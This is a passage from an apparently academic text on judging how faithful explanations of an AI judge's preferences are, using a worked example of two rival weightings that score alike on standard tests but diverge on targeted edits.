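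Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human approval from any score of faithfulness. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation of a model is faithful, since they would not need the explanation if they already understood the model. The same argument applies to ratings by an AI judge, which He and colleagues included among their measures. It is somewhat weaker for labellers, who may know something about their own reasons. Their approval is relevant in its own right if the score is meant to measure what they value rather than what influenced them. But length may have swayed a labeller's choices even if she rejects it as a reason, so her rejection does not show that the finding was wrong.

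### Two rival weightings on the same scores

Suppose the judge's true weights on accuracy, detail and kindness are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the file's three types of comparison appear in equal numbers. One researcher reports weights of 1.5, 0 and 0.5 (the accuracy account). Another reports 0, 1.5 and 0.5 (the detail account). Each account predicts that the judge will pick the response with the higher weighted sum.

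| Score | Accuracy account | Detail account |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction accuracy on the file | 72% | 72% |
| Accuracy on the file's conflicts | 73% | 73% |
| Fall in prediction after deleting the heaviest principle | 32 points | 32 points |
| Named principles that pass a test of direction | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Accuracy on new conflicts between accuracy and detail | 62% | 38% |
| Average edit error | 7 points | 14 points |
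| Weight error | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The true weights would also score 72% on the file, so the file gives neither researcher a reason to look for a better account. The deletion score uses pairs on which accuracy and detail favor the same response and kindness favors neither. On these pairs, deleting the principle with the largest weight lowers the prediction from 82% to 50% in both accounts. Both accounts also pass the direction test, because the judge does like accuracy, detail and kindness, and the test does not check the quality that each account leaves out.

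The accuracy account and the detail account make different predictions about edits that change only accuracy or only detail. When an edit only makes a response more accurate, the judge picks the edited version 73% of the time, while the accuracy account predicts 82% and the detail account predicts 50%. When an edit only adds detail, the judge picks the edited version 62% of the time, while the accuracy account predicts 50% and the detail account predicts 82%. Both accounts predict the effect of kindness exactly.

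The accuracy account does better on every score that differs between the two accounts, but it still wrongly gives detail no influence. Asking the judge might not correct this error, because her stated reasons could contain it too.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or types of input, instead of asking whether it is faithful or not. Here, an auditor could report that the accuracy account is exact for edits to kindness, 9 points too high for edits to accuracy, and 12 points too low for edits to detail.
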